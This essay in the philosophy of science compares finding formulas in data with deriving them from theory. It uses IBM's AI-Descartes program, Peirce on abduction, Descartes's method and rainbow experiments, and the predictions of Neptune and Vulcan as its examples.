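# Discovery from data and discovery from theory

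## Where hypotheses come from and what they are tested against

Scientists get their hypotheses mainly from the theories they already accept and the data they have collected. One physicist may work out from accepted principles what ought to happen and then measure it, while another may notice a regularity in a table of numbers and then ask why it holds. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about which route deserves more trust. Historians usually associate René Descartes with reasoning from principles and Francis Bacon with collecting facts. Computers now carry out parts of both routes, which has added new cases to the debate.

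AI-Descartes is a program that researchers at IBM, Samsung and several universities built to find formulas in experimental data. In *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2023) write that their design was inspired by Descartes, who stressed the role of logical deduction, and not observation alone, in discovery. They write that others start from theory and test it against data, whereas they "obtain hypotheses from data and assess them against theory." IBM Research gives a similar account on its project web page, *AI-Descartes*, writing that people traditionally derived symbolic models from first principles, often by hand, and then tested them against experiments, whereas statistical algorithms now produce models quickly but need large amounts of data.

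A reader who knows Descartes as a champion of deduction would expect a program named after him to begin with principles, but this one begins with measurements. Whether the name fits depends on what Descartes meant by deduction and how much he left to experiment. A largely separate disagreement is about what a proof from theory adds to a formula that someone has already found in data.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

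The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used a bag of beans to illustrate the basic kinds of inference in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878). *Deduction* is inference in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, all the beans from this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag, so these beans are white. *Induction* goes from observed cases to a general claim that also covers unobserved ones. For example, these beans are from this bag and they are white, so all the beans from this bag are white. *Abduction* is inference to a hypothesis that would explain an observation. Peirce imagined walking into a room with several bags of beans and a handful of white beans on the table. He finds that one of the bags holds only white beans, so he infers that the handful probably came from that bag. Peirce coined the word "abduction", but in 1878 he called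 this kind of inference "hypothesis".

Only deduction guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion. The induction that every bean in the bag is white fails if there is a black one at the bottom, and the abduction that the handful on the table came from the bag fails if it came out of somebody's pocket. New information can therefore overturn an induction or an abduction even when every premise is true, which never happens to a valid deduction. However, a deductive conclusion never goes beyond what the premises logically contain, and it may be false if a premise is false. If some of the beans in the bag were not white, the deduction that the handful is white would still be valid, but the handful might include beans of another color.

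Igor Douven, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), gives the discovery of Neptune as an example of abduction in science. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory of gravitation and the assumption that the solar system had no further planets. Newton's theory might have been false, but it had a long record of success, so John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an unseen eighth planet as the better explanation. Observers found the planet soon afterwards. Data prompted this hypothesis, but nobody could have framed it without Newton's theory, because the orbit looked wrong only when compared with the theory's prediction.

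For Douven the mark of abduction is the appeal to explanation, and an inference that rests on observed frequencies alone is induction. Peirce drew the line in a similar place and applied it to formulas, which makes the 1878 essay surprisingly close to the present dispute. Suppose a scientist measures the volume of a fixed mass of water at several temperatures. A few readings suggest that the relative volume *v* depends on the temperature *t* in roughly this way:

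*v* = 1 + *at* + *bt*² + *ct*³

Readings at other, randomly chosen temperatures bear this out, and the scientist then calculates the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that fit best. Peirce explained that physicists call the result an empirical formula because it rests on induction and no hypothesis explains it. He did not rate such formulas highly. He preferred a formula with no more arbitrary numbers than the units of measurement require, which he considered a law of nature, and he expected scientists to look for a hypothesis to explain it sooner or later.

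Peirce's example was Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the law holds because a gas consists of small particles in rapid motion. Boyle's law was then the only evidence for this hypothesis, and Peirce thought that scientists had been right to neglect it. The hypothesis became credible later, once physicists had connected it to other facts and to the principles of mechanics. So the practice of finding a formula in data and then asking how it fits with theory is much older than any computer program.

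### Origin and support

Where a hypothesis comes from is a separate question from what supports it. A hypothesis can have excellent support even if it came to someone in a dream, or very little even if a careful researcher drew it from ten thousand measurements. Philosophers call the first question one of *discovery* and the second one of *justification*, terms often associated with Hans Reichenbach. On the most common reading, discovery and justification can overlap in time, since a researcher can start assessing a theory before they finish inventing it.

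Where a hypothesis comes from is easily confused with what it is tested against, as discussions of abduction show. Peirce thought of abduction as the way scientists form explanatory hypotheses. Most philosophers now use the word for a way of justifying hypotheses, which they call "inference to the best explanation". Douven's *Peirce on Abduction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Peirce's scheme as follows. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If a hypothesis, A, were true, C would be expected. So there are some grounds for suspecting that A is true. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that A cannot come from this inference, because anyone who uses the second premise has already thought of A. The scheme may instead be a way to decide which ideas are worth testing, a reading that Frankfurt considered but eventually rejected.

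Laudan (1980), in *Why was the Logic of Discovery Abandoned?*, criticized the same confusion among philosophers of science. Russ Hanson wanted a logic of discovery but recommended abduction, which Laudan regarded as a method for evaluating hypotheses. Reichenbach held that discovery had no philosophical significance, yet he defended a rule of induction that is a technique for discovering regularities.

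AI-Descartes generates candidate formulas from data and tests them against both the data and the theory. For each candidate, it calculates one distance from the data and another from the theory.

### Three orders of work

In a slide from the talk *Derivable Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio (2023) compared three routes to a new formula. The routes differ in where the hypothesis comes from and in what the scientist or machine tests it against.

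| Order | Source of the hypothesis | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-first | Accepted theory | Data | Einstein's time dilation, later checked with clocks |
| Data-first | Data | Further data | Peirce's formula for the expansion of water |
| Data-then-theory | Data | Background theory | AI-Descartes on Langmuir's equation for gases on surfaces |

*Background theory* here means the accepted principles against which someone checks a new hypothesis. People have to write these principles out as axioms for a machine to use them. A formula is *derivable* if it can be proved from the background theory by deduction alone.

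The data-first row includes a test, whereas Cornelio's slide shows machine learning and regression going straight from data to a new formula. Peirce's scientist, by contrast, took new readings. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of automated science, King (2026) adds Balmer's formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, two better-known regularities that were found in data long before anyone could explain them.

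Research does not always fit in one row. The Neptune case uses both theory and data from the start. So does AI-Hilbert, a later program that King describes as looking for polynomial laws consistent with both the data and the axioms.

The theory-first order is also easy to confuse with the *hypothetico-deductive method*, in which scientists propose a hypothesis from any source, deduce observable consequences from it and check them. The hypothesis can be a formula that a computer found in data or one that Einstein derived from postulates. Theorists working in the theory-first order use deduction to reach a hypothesis, while scientists using the hypothetico-deductive method use it to derive predictions from one. AI-Descartes uses deduction to connect an existing formula to the axioms.

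AI-Descartes uses two kinds of software. One, symbolic regression, searches for a formula that fits data and whose form nobody has fixed in advance. It combines variables, constants and operators such as +, ×, ÷ and √ into candidate formulas and looks for ones that fit closely without being too complicated.

An automated theorem prover takes a set of axioms and a conjecture and searches for a proof that the conjecture follows from the axioms. A person or another system must supply the conjecture, and for some logics no general procedure can decide in every case whether it follows.

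Many formulas may fit a small or noisy dataset about equally well, and symbolic regression alone cannot determine which ones agree with established physics. A theorem prover can, within its limits, but it needs formulas to check. Cornelio and colleagues considered starting from the theory, but noted that no practical reasoning tool could take a set of axioms and generate theorems consistent with experimental data. They reversed the usual order partly because of this limitation in the available software.

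### Generative and consequentialist methods

The philosophers Larry Laudan and Thomas Nickles described an older disagreement, about what supports a claim, that cuts across the three orders. A *generative* method supports a claim by deriving it from phenomena, so the way a researcher arrives at the claim is also the reason to believe it. A *consequentialist* method supports a claim by comparing its consequences with phenomena, regardless of how anyone thought of it.

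The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* presents Bacon as a standard example of the generative view. Bacon's investigator collects phenomena and experimental facts in tables, evaluates the tables, and refines the first results with further experiments. Done properly, this yields secure knowledge of the general properties that produce the phenomena, with no need for a separate stage of justification. Newton likewise wanted to deduce propositions from phenomena, and thought this made them more secure than testing their consequences would. He claimed only "moral certainty" for the results, which falls short of absolute certainty. Newton's "deduction" is broader than the sense defined above, since a law about all bodies goes beyond the bodies anyone has observed. Christiaan Huygens held the consequentialist view that propositions had to be tested by comparing their consequences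 with observations.

Nickles (1998), in *Discovery, logic of*, also counts Descartes among the generativists, with Bacon and Newton. Including Descartes requires a slightly wider notion of generation, which Nickles allows for by noting that the logic of these methods could be deductive, inductive or both. The generativists all believed that a correct method worked like a logical derivation and so gave a claim the strongest possible justification. By the middle of the nineteenth century, this view was giving way to the method of hypothesis. In the twentieth century, Karl Popper and most of the logical positivists completed the shift and left the study of discovery to historians and psychologists.

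Some people combined parts of both views. William Whewell, writing in 1840, thought that no rule could produce the "happy thought" that begins a discovery. But he required the resulting hypothesis to be inferable from the known facts before any testing, and then to predict new ones.

A proof of the kind AI-Descartes looks for doesn't fit neatly with either generativism or consequentialism. It is a derivation, as a generativist would want, but it starts from accepted theory rather than phenomena, and it comes after the formula has been found by other means. It also doesn't compare the formula's consequences with any new observation, so a strict consequentialist, who doesn't object to finding a formula by searching data, may still wonder what the proof adds.

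### Four points of dispute

The positions differ first on how much theory a search of data needs. Even in AI-Descartes, people choose the operators, limit the complexity of the formulas and, where they know the physical dimensions of the variables, require the formulas to be consistent with them. King argues that scientists can discover only what their language allows them to represent. People can disagree about whether choices like these already amount to a theory, and about how many more a search needs before its results mean anything.

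Another question is whether it matters that the data came before the hypothesis. *Accommodation* is fitting a hypothesis to facts already known, and *prediction* is deducing facts that were not used to build it. Peirce wanted researchers to state a hypothesis as a question before making the observations that would test it. But the order is irrelevant if only the logical relation between hypothesis and evidence counts.

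Cornelio and colleagues find models that can be derived from established theory appealing because they are "arguably correct, predictive, and insightful". King holds that a proof can show that a conclusion follows from a mathematical model, but that experimental evidence is needed to show that the model describes the physical world.

The last question is whether a machine that reverses the usual order follows the scientific method. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues called their work an important step "towards automating the scientific method" in an earlier preprint, *AI Descartes* (2021). King would keep the name "AI Scientist" for systems that integrate substantial parts of the loop from hypotheses through experiments to revised beliefs. The question is hard partly because there may be no single scientific method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Method*, very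 few philosophers still argue for one methodology that covers all of science.

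## What Descartes held about deduction and experiment

René Descartes (1596–1650), now read mostly for his philosophy, also worked on optics, the weather, the planets and the human body. He described his method most fully in the *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he probably wrote mainly in the 1620s and never finished. In 1637 he published a much shorter account, the *Discourse on the Method*, with essays on optics, meteorology and geometry that he offered as samples of what the method could do.

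Descartes argued that a physics deduced from principles would need experiments, and his essays of 1637 contain a good deal of experimental work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes*, the common picture is of a man who wanted all science to resemble Euclid's geometry, with valid deductions from self-evident truths and little use for observation. That picture is partly accurate, especially for the *Rules*.

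### Intuition, deduction and enumeration

In Rule 2 (in *Philosophical Essays and Correspondence*), Descartes rejects all knowledge that is only probable. He recognizes two paths to knowledge, experience and deduction. He holds that experience is often deceptive, but that even a minimally rational mind cannot perform a deduction wrongly. He thinks people make mistakes because they rely on experiences they have not properly understood or because they judge rashly. He considers arithmetic and geometry the most certain sciences because they assume nothing that experience could make doubtful.

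Descartes used *intuition* to mean a conception so clear and easy that an attentive mind cannot doubt it. His examples are that he exists, that he thinks, and that a triangle has just three sides. He thought that inferences needed intuition too. To know that 2 plus 2 equals 3 plus 1, a person has to intuit that each sum is 4 and also that the conclusion follows. The main objects of intuition are what he called simple natures, such as extension, shape and motion, which the mind cannot break down into anything it knows more distinctly.

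By *deduction*, Descartes meant inferring what follows necessarily from things already known with certainty, in an unbroken train of thought in which the mind intuits every step. This is narrower than the modern sense, which also covers valid arguments from doubtful premises. He compared a long deduction to a chain. Nobody can take in all the links at a glance, but we know that the last is connected to the first if we have gone through them in order and remember that each was joined to the next. The certainty of a long deduction therefore depends partly on memory.

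*Enumeration* is partly a remedy for weak memory. Someone who has worked out how magnitude A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E does not yet see how A relates to E. Descartes advised running through the series until one could pass from one end to the other with almost no help from memory. Tarek Dika, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Method* (2020), distinguishes five senses of the word in Descartes, including a preliminary survey that breaks a complex problem into simpler ones and puts them in order.

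Descartes called another kind of enumeration "induction". His example was the claim that a circle has a greater area than any other figure with the same perimeter. He thought one could establish this by proving it for a few particular figures. A modern mathematician would not accept this as a proof, yet Descartes considered an adequate enumeration more certain than any other kind of proof except intuition. So even in the *Rules*, where he is strictest, he counted as certain some inferences that are not deductive in the modern sense.

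He also thought that his kind of deduction could find new truths, whereas the syllogism, the standard form of argument in the universities, could not. An example of a syllogism is that if all men are mortal and all Greeks are men, then all Greeks are mortal. In Rule 10, Descartes objected that logicians cannot construct a syllogism with a true conclusion unless they already know the truth they are deducing. He thought syllogisms were useful only for explaining known arguments to other people, and wanted to move them from philosophy to rhetoric. Descartes' deductions also depend on their content, whereas a syllogism is valid because of its form, whatever its terms refer to. For example, someone who thinks about shape sees that nothing could have a shape without being extended in space.

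I doubt that the contrast is as sharp as he made it.

The conclusion of a Cartesian deduction follows from its premises just as a syllogism's does, and a syllogism can surprise someone who has never put its premises together. Descartes's method adds a way to look for the premises. In Rule 5, he tells the investigator to reduce an obscure problem step by step to simpler ones, until they reach something they can intuit, and then to work back through the same steps to the original problem.

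### The lens problem

As an example in Rule 8, Descartes asks for the shape of the "anaclastic" line, the curve that bends parallel rays of light so that they all meet at one point. Someone who knows only mathematics will soon realize that the answer depends on the law of refraction, which relates the angles of a ray before and after it crosses a surface. They must stop there, because this law belongs to physics. Descartes forbids them to take it from experience, which he considers certain only for perfectly simple things. He also forbids them to guess it, because they would find only the curve that follows from their guess.

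Someone who also studies physics can go further. The table follows a reconstruction by the philosopher Daniel Garber, reproduced in Brissey's *Towards Descartes' Scientific Method of Doubt* (2018). The right-hand column combines Rule 8 with Dika's view of where observation comes in.

| Question, from the top down | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| What curve brings parallel rays to one point? | Deduction from the law of refraction |
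| How does the angle of refraction depend on the angle of incidence? | Deduction from the cause of refraction |
| How does passing from one medium into another bend light? | Deduction, with **observation** of different media |
| How does a ray penetrate a transparent body? | Deduction, with **observation** of different media |
| What is light? | Deduction, or analogy with other natural powers |
| What is a natural power? | Intuition |

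The investigator works down to the last question, answers it by intuition, and then answers the others in reverse order. If the nature of light is not clear at once, they list other natural powers and look for one that resembles it. In Rule 9's example, moving one end of a stick moves the other end at the same instant, so a power can pass instantly to a distant place even though a stone cannot.

Descartes does not say in Rule 8 that any step needs observation. Dika argues that the investigator has to observe light in different transparent materials to learn that the material makes a difference. Brissey thinks observation comes in even earlier, because the opening question assumes that someone has seen light bend, and Descartes may have drawn on his own refraction experiments of the 1620s. They have a good case, since nobody could learn that light bends in water by thinking about what a natural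 power is. But this makes experience a source of questions, and Descartes still wanted to deduce the law itself.

Rule 8 leaves the answers blank. In the *Optics* of 1637 Descartes supplied the law of refraction by comparing light to a tennis ball that breaks through a thin linen sheet and loses half its speed. The sheet resists the ball's downward motion but not its sideways motion, so the ball goes on moving sideways as fast as before. It now takes twice as long to travel any given distance, and in that time it moves twice as far to the side. Let *i* be the angle between the ball's path and the perpendicular before it hits the sheet, and *r* the angle afterwards. Then sin *r* is twice sin *i*. The general law is

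sin *i* = *n* sin *r*

where *n* is a constant that depends on the two media, and equals ½ for this ball and sheet.

The law is correct, but the derivation has problems. Dika mentions the objection that water would slow a ball all the way down, not only at the surface. The analogy also gets the speeds backwards, because a ball would bend toward the perpendicular on entering water only if it sped up, whereas light bends that way and slows down. Descartes therefore reached a true law from a false picture of light, so the law's success was poor evidence for the picture. His derivation also gives no value for *n*, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has to measure for each pair of substances.

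### Laws from God, details from experiment

Descartes thought he could deduce the most general laws of nature without any experiment. He argued in *The World* and the *Principles of Philosophy* that God set matter in motion and never changes, and therefore preserves the same total quantity of motion, which Descartes measured as size times speed. He argued from the same premise that a body stays at rest or in motion until another body changes its state. These laws were far less mathematical than they may sound today. Schuster (2000), in *Descartes Opticien*, writes that the dynamics of particles in *The World* had nothing to do with the mathematical treatment of velocities, accelerations, masses and forces.

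Descartes recognized in Part VI of the *Discourse* that general laws of this kind were not enough to explain particular effects. He wrote that nature is so vast, and his principles so simple and general, that almost any particular effect could be deduced from them "in many different ways". His greatest difficulty was finding the right way, and the only solution he knew was to look for observations that would turn out differently depending on which explanation was correct. God could have put countless other kinds of bodies on the earth, so Descartes could not deduce from the principles alone which kinds are here. In the old English translation in SparkNotes' *Part VI*, he concludes that we must "set the Effects before the Causes".

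The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Descartes as holding that theory determines what form a law must take, and experiments then eliminate all the possible laws but one. Descartes cited William Harvey's experiments on the circulation of the blood as an example. He believed that a powerful enough mind could deduce even the detailed laws, and that people need experiments because the world is too complicated for them to do this. Even on this account, elimination establishes the surviving explanation only if nobody has overlooked another one.

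### The rainbow

Descartes wrote in the *Meteorology* that he could not have chosen a better subject than the rainbow to demonstrate his method. His study, which Dika reconstructs in detail, begins with the observation that rainbows appear in the spray of fountains as well as in the sky. He concluded that they must come from the way sunlight acts on drops of water. Because he knew that the drops are round and that their size does not affect the appearance of the bow, he used a large round glass flask of water as a giant raindrop.

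He held the flask up in sunlight and saw a brilliant red spot near the bottom when his line of sight made an angle of about 42 degrees with the sun's rays. Moving the flask left or right made no difference as long as the angle stayed the same. At a slightly smaller angle, the red gave way to yellow, blue and other colors. A fainter red spot appeared near the top of the flask at about 52 degrees. There the other colors appeared when he made the angle slightly larger, and all color vanished when he made it slightly smaller. These positions and color orders match those of the bright primary rainbow and the weaker secondary bow, with its colors reversed, that people sometimes see above it, so a sky full of drops would produce both.

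Descartes then traced the light through the flask by blocking it. The bright red disappeared when he put a dark object anywhere on a particular path, and it remained when he covered the whole flask except for the two points where that path entered and left. Light on this path bends as it enters the water, reflects off the back of the flask, and bends again as it leaves. The light that produces the fainter red reflects twice inside the flask. He concluded that two refractions and one reflection cause the primary bow, and that two refractions and two reflections cause the secondary one.

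This did not explain why only some of the rays that pass through a drop produce colors, so Descartes looked for another object that produced the same colors and chose a glass prism. Its surfaces are flat, and the light passing through it bent noticeably only once and did not reflect, yet it cast all the colors of the rainbow on a sheet of paper. The colors therefore do not require a curved surface, a reflection or a second refraction. For Dika, this overturned the interim conclusion. The path Descartes had traced through the drop was still right, but most of its features turned out to be irrelevant to why colors appear.

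With the prism he also discovered the role of shadow, which he had not seen with the flask. He had covered the prism's lower face except for a narrow opening. When he removed the cover, the colors vanished, and when he made the opening too wide, the middle of the patch turned white, with colors only at the edges. He concluded that colors need light, refraction and a boundary with shadow. But these conditions could not explain why one edge of the patch was red and the other blue or violet, since all three were present at both edges.

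Descartes could not explain this difference from the flask or the prism, so he turned to his theory of light. He supposed that light is an action of tiny balls, and that refraction next to a shadow makes some of them tend to spin faster and others slower. In this theory, the fastest spin produces red and the slowest produces blue. He explained the two angles separately, by showing that many of the rays that leave a drop crowd together near 42 and 52 degrees, and that too few leave in other directions to produce visible color.

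Descartes's explanation of the angles is still accepted, but his explanation of the colors by spinning balls is not. Newton later showed that white light already contains rays of different colors, which a prism bends by different amounts. Descartes had checked the angles and the path of the light by manipulating the flask, but he had no way to observe the spin, so he had to rely on his theory alone for the part that turned out to be wrong.

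### Causes proved by their effects

The tiny balls are an example of what Descartes called "suppositions". In Part VI of the *Discourse* he admitted that readers might be shocked to find him using them without proof. He replied that his last conclusions "are demonstrated by the first which are their causes", and that the effects in turn demonstrate the causes. He denied that this was circular, because experience already makes most of the effects certain. The causes therefore serve mainly to explain the effects, which prove them.

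The astronomer Jean-Baptiste Morin objected in 1638 that it is circular to prove effects from a cause and then prove the cause by the same effects. Descartes agreed that this would be circular, but insisted in his reply (*Selected Correspondence of Descartes*, 2013) that proving and explaining are different. He added that nothing is wrong with proving a cause from several independently known effects and then using that cause to prove another effect that is still in doubt. This is a good answer to the charge, since each step starts from something already established.

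Morin's other objection, that nothing is easier than to fit a cause to an effect, was harder to answer. Descartes accepted that this is often true of a single effect, but thought it much harder to fit one cause to many different effects unless that cause is the true one. He claimed to have explained vision, salt, winds, clouds, snow, thunder and the rainbow from the single assumption that all bodies consist of parts.

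However, he also had to assume that the parts of different bodies have different shapes. He considered this a minor addition, but it is a larger one if he could choose the shapes to suit each effect. In another letter he attributed the taste of salt to the sharpness of its particles, and its power to preserve meat to their hardness and inflexibility. The more freely he could choose such properties, the less support his explanations gained from fitting the facts.

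Marin Mersenne, a friar who passed letters between many scholars of the time, asked Descartes whether his account of refraction was a demonstration. Descartes replied on 27 May 1638 that it was, as far as one was possible in physics without first proving the principles of physics from metaphysics, which he hoped to do some day. He said that geometrical demonstrations were impossible in physics, and that if only they counted, Archimedes had demonstrated nothing in mechanics and Ptolemy nothing in astronomy. In such subjects, he wrote, people are satisfied if an author's assumptions do not obviously conflict with experience and the reasoning contains no logical error, "even if their assumptions aren't strictly true".

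Descartes told Mersenne that a critic could refute him only by showing, through experiment or reasoning, that his assumptions were false, or by showing that his conclusions did not follow from them. He had no patience with people who rejected his results merely because he had not proved the assumptions. This standard is far less strict than the one in the *Rules*, where he refused to accept anything merely probable and told the student of lenses not to guess.

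### The dispute over his method

Scholars disagree about how to reconcile these texts. Desmond Clarke and Charles Larmore argued in the early 1980s that Part VI of the *Discourse* contains a new method, in which Descartes reasons from effects to causes. They identified it with the hypothetico-deductive method, in which observation alone confirms a hypothesis. According to Slovaronline's *Descartes*, an article on his methodology, his contemporaries also thought of him as a hypothetical reasoner, and critics after Newton complained that he offered mere hypotheses where Newton's physics offered certainty.

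Garber and Dika hold that experiment was part of Descartes' deductive method from the beginning. On their reading, experiments helped him break a problem into simpler ones and so determine which deductions he had to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that Descartes claimed he could deduce his suppositions from first principles, and that the hypothetico-deductive method does not allow for such a demonstration.

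The rainbow study supports Garber and Dika. Descartes varied the conditions until he knew what he had to explain, rather than starting with a hypothesis about color and testing its consequences, and his work with the prism led him to a question he could not have asked before. The argument about first principles is less convincing. Someone who tests a hypothesis by its consequences can also hope to derive it from deeper principles later, and in 1637 Descartes gave his readers the tests and only promised the derivation. Clarke and Larmore are therefore close to the truth about the evidence he offered for his suppositions, even if he was aiming for more.

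Other scholars doubt that the method explains much of his science. Brissey reports that John Schuster considers a single scientific method a myth, and thinks Descartes described his discoveries in terms of the method after making them, to promote them. Garber himself has argued that Descartes gradually stopped using the method of the *Rules* as his interests changed. Brissey accepts that Descartes did not make his major discoveries by following the method, but reads it as an account of how people *ought* to make discoveries. If that is right, the order in which Descartes presented an argument is weak evidence of how he arrived at it.

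### Where deduction from principles failed

Descartes' laws of collision show what could go wrong when he relied on principles. He held that a smaller body can never move a larger one that is at rest, however fast the smaller one is moving, and that it bounces back at the same speed. Anyone who has seen a small ball knock a heavier one along a smooth floor has reason to doubt this. Descartes anticipated this objection by saying that his rules applied to perfectly hard bodies isolated from everything around them, which made the rules difficult to test.

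Christiaan Huygens later worked out the correct rules for bodies that rebound perfectly. By these rules, if a body of size 1 moving at speed 3 hits a body of size 2 at rest, the small body bounces back at speed 1 and the large one moves off at speed 2. Size multiplied by speed comes to 3 before the collision, but to 1 + 4 = 5 afterwards. The total stays at 3 only if motion in the opposite direction counts as negative, which gives −1 + 4. Descartes had ignored direction when adding up quantities of motion, so the law he had deduced from God's immutability was false. Even if God is immutable, that does not settle which quantity stays the same.

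Descartes's vortex theory failed on a larger scale. In the *Principles of Philosophy*, he held that a fluid fills the heavens and carries the planets around in whirlpools. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newton showed that this theory was inconsistent with the elliptical orbits Kepler had established from observations. Some of Descartes's French followers defended the theory for a while, but it eventually became a historical curiosity.

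William Whewell and others later argued that Descartes's method was sound and that he had only misapplied it. Any method can be defended this way. But if Descartes misapplied his method, he did so while confident that his principles were evident and that his deductions followed from them. Such confidence therefore does not distinguish a correct deduction from a mistaken one, and in both these cases only evidence about how bodies move exposed the mistake.

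### Whether the AI-Descartes description is fair

The IBM Research team fairly describes Descartes as someone who stressed deduction as well as evidence. He used deduction both to form discoveries and to validate them. But the description leaves out his reason for needing experiments, and that reason matters for the comparison with the program.

IBM Research is less careful on the project web page, where it lists the four rules of method from the *Discourse* and claims that AI-Descartes follows them. The first rule on the list is to accept nothing that is not self-evident, but Descartes also accepted the remote conclusions of long deductions, which are not self-evident. More importantly, the program takes its axioms from its users without checking whether they are evident, and the same page describes Newton's laws as wrong but still useful as background knowledge. When he wrote the *Rules*,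 Descartes would have refused to build on such axioms, but he might have been more tolerant when he wrote the letter to Mersenne, in which he accepted Ptolemy's demonstrations despite their doubtful assumptions.

Descartes could deduce the same effect from his principles in many ways, so he needed observations to choose among the deductions. AI-Descartes has the opposite problem, because it can find many formulas that fit the same data and uses deduction to choose among them. Still, Descartes worked in the same order as the program when he studied light. He arrived at his suppositions about light from its effects, and he told Morin that he was saving their demonstration for another place.

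## The case for deriving hypotheses from theory and testing them on data

Descartes' laws of collision failed because he deduced them from bad principles. Starting from theory looks much more attractive when the theory is good. By the 1840s, astronomers had been checking Newton's law of gravitation against observations for a century and a half, and could use it to predict a planet's position years in advance.

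A formula fitted to measurements may fail outside their range, often without warning. Newton's law, however, applies even to bodies that nobody has measured or seen. Someone who deduces a result from it knows why the result should hold, and usually needs fewer observations, because the theory already fixes the form of the relation and leaves only a few numbers to measure.

### Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then found 17 older records of it, going back to 1690, by observers who had mistaken it for a star. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes how nobody could fit the old and new positions into a single orbit. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled tables of the planet's motion, blamed the old observers, but Uranus soon strayed from the predictions based on modern observations too. A collision with a comet could not explain this, because it would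 have changed the orbit only once and the changes continued. Neither drag from a thin medium nor a heavy moon fit the data. The remaining explanations were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun or that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course.

Urbain Le Verrier never doubted the law of gravity, so he looked for an unseen planet that could be disturbing the orbit of Uranus. To work back from the disturbance to the planet, he had to solve for seven unknowns. Three were the planet's period, its mass and the date on which it lined up with Uranus. The other four described the orbit Uranus would follow without the planet's pull. He simplified the problem by assuming that the planet lay in the plane of the Earth's orbit and by using a rule of thumb for a first guess at its distance. Then he searched for the orbit that left the smallest differences between the calculated and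 observed positions of Uranus.

Le Verrier announced his final result in Paris on 31 August 1846 and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September. That night, he read out star positions while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart. One star was not on the chart, and by the next night it had moved. The table uses Krajnović's figures to compare the planet Le Verrier had calculated with the one they found.

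| | Le Verrier's planet | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Longitude as seen from the Sun, on the night of discovery | 325°58′ | 326°57′ |
| Average distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | 36.15 | 30.11 |
| Eccentricity of the orbit (circle = 0) | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Period in years | 217.4 | 164.8 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | about 37 | about 17 |

Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position to within a degree but got its orbit badly wrong. The planet's actual average distance from the Sun fell outside the limits he had set, 35.04 and 37.90 astronomical units. Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician, declared that Galle had found Neptune by "a happy accident".

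That was unfair. The biographical article *Le Verrier* reports the astronomer John Herschel's defense that the task had been to find where the disturbing body was at that moment. Neptune disturbs Uranus strongly only while the two are roughly in line with the Sun, as they were in 1822. The observations therefore determined Neptune's position in those decades but barely constrained the rest of its orbit. A hypothetical planet placed too far away could also exert about the right pull if it was given too much mass. Peirce later accepted that Neptune accounts for the irregularities of Uranus.

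The rule of thumb had misled Le Verrier about the distance. This was the Titius–Bode rule, a regularity that people had found in the data and could not explain. It gives a planet's distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, as

*a* = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

where *n* goes up by one from each planet to the next. For Uranus, *n* is 6 and the rule gives 19.6, close to the true value of 19.2. It had also worked for the asteroids. For the next planet it gives 38.8, and Neptune is at about 30. So the ingredient that came from data alone broke down just beyond the known planets, while Newton's theory led Galle to the right patch of sky.

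Neptune had also been in observers' data for decades before its discovery. Jérôme Lalande recorded it on two nights in May 1795 and marked the entries as doubtful because the "star" seemed to have moved. He had no reason to suspect a planet. But Newton's theory was not enough by itself either, since nobody can deduce from it how many planets there are. Adams used the same theory in England, but his predictions ranged over more than 20 degrees, and he published none of them before the discovery.

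### Vulcan

Le Verrier then went back to Mercury, whose motion astronomers had also had trouble explaining. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts slowly around the Sun from one orbit to the next. In 1859 he calculated that the pull of the other planets should move it by 527 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The observed shift was 38 arcseconds larger, and later astronomers raised the excess to 43. According to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, his colleagues did not doubt the result and welcomed it because they expected it to lead to a discovery.

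Le Verrier reasoned about Mercury as he had about Uranus, that the pull of unseen matter was disturbing its orbit. Sheehan and Misch (2016), in *A special centennial*, describe how he calculated that a planet at 0.17 of the Earth's distance from the Sun would need about as much mass as Mercury. But he realized that such a planet would outshine Mercury, so people should have noticed it during total eclipses or seen it cross the face of the Sun. He therefore thought a ring of small bodies was more likely.

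Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had seen a small dark spot cross the Sun on 26 March 1859. Le Verrier traveled to the village, questioned him, and believed him. He calculated an orbit for the planet, which he called Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it at the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869 and found nothing. Le Verrier died in 1877, still believing in Vulcan. At the eclipse of 1878, the American astronomer James Craig Watson reported two reddish objects near the Sun, but no search ever established that either was a planet.

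Albert Einstein solved the problem in 1915 by replacing Newton's theory. In general relativity, the orbit of a planet turns a little even if no other body disturbs it. The angle per revolution, in radians, is

ε = 24π³*a*² / [*T*²*c*²(1 − *e*²)]

Here *a* is half the long axis of the orbit, *T* the time of one revolution, *e* the eccentricity and *c* the speed of light. For Mercury, *a* is 57.9 million kilometers, *T* is 7.60 million seconds and *e* is 0.206. This gives about 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, per revolution. Mercury goes around the Sun 415 times in a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds per century. Einstein's *Foundation of General Relativity* (1916) gives the same figure.

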